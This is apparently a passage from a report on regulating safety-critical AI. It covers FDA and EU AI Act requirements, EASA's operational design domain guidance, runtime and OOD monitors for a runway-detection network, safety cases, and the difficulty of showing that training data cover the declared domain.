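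In August 2026 the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the proposed framework's two axes are how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. Both affect H in the model above. Independence matters because the same mistake by the image-triage program does far more harm if no radiologist reads the scan. But the FDA document is only a discussion paper about generative AI, and an ordinary skin-lesion classifier is not generative.

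### What the EU asks for

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose and to allow human oversight. It sets no limit on calibration error and does not require an OOD detector, so developers have to show in some other way that their choice is adequate. These requirements do not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending regulation that extends the Act's deadlines came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

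The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It published the proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the CAA Czech Republic's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as a general framework for systems that assist or work in a team with people, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation. The proposals are not binding until the EU adopts them.

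EASA's existing guidance puts more weight on operating limits than the FDA's draft does. Developers must declare the AI component's operational design domain (ODD). In a 2026 paper, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared domain, including evidence from performance monitoring. Torens and Gupta (2025) summarize certification guidance as requiring that environmental conditions be supervised during operation and checked against the training distribution, which is a form of OOD detection.

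Valentin and colleagues identify three things that developers should monitor under EASA's guidance while the system runs: the input, the output and the network's internal representation of the situation. Uncertainty estimates can be used to check the output, so calibration is useful here too, but only as one of several safeguards. For the internal representation, Valentin and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether the network has found enough features of a runway, such as its edges and markings. It reached an AUROC of 0.96, although the data set was artificial.

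Aviation's safety target helps explain this preference for limits and monitors. Valentin and colleagues give the target as no more than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Demonstrating such a rate by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure. That is equivalent to every commercial flight for 37 years, assuming roughly 40 million flights a year of two hours each. No calibration plot could confirm a probability that small, so engineers have to argue from the design of the whole system, including what happens when a component fails.

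Hodge and colleagues describe the usual form of this argument, a safety case, which combines documented evidence with reasoning for why the system is acceptably safe. The developers have to maintain it while the system is in use. A monitor helps by recording when the safety case's assumptions no longer hold, and the developers should decide in advance how to respond to each alert.

Declaring the limits is easier than showing that the training data cover them. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* that EASA's guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage, with no critical gaps. The runway experiment had limits on six values, such as the aircraft's distance from the runway and its roll. Dividing each value into ten ranges would give a million combinations. The 7,868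 training images within the limits would cover less than 1% of them, even if no two images shared a combination.

The collection also had 4,344 images outside the limits, which Dario and colleagues removed before training. The limits required clear daylight, but the data set had no record of the weather, so the ODD monitor could not check that condition. An aircraft in fog could pass the monitor while its camera sent the network images unlike any it had trained on. Detecting those images would require a separate OOD monitor or a weather sensor connected to the ODD monitor.
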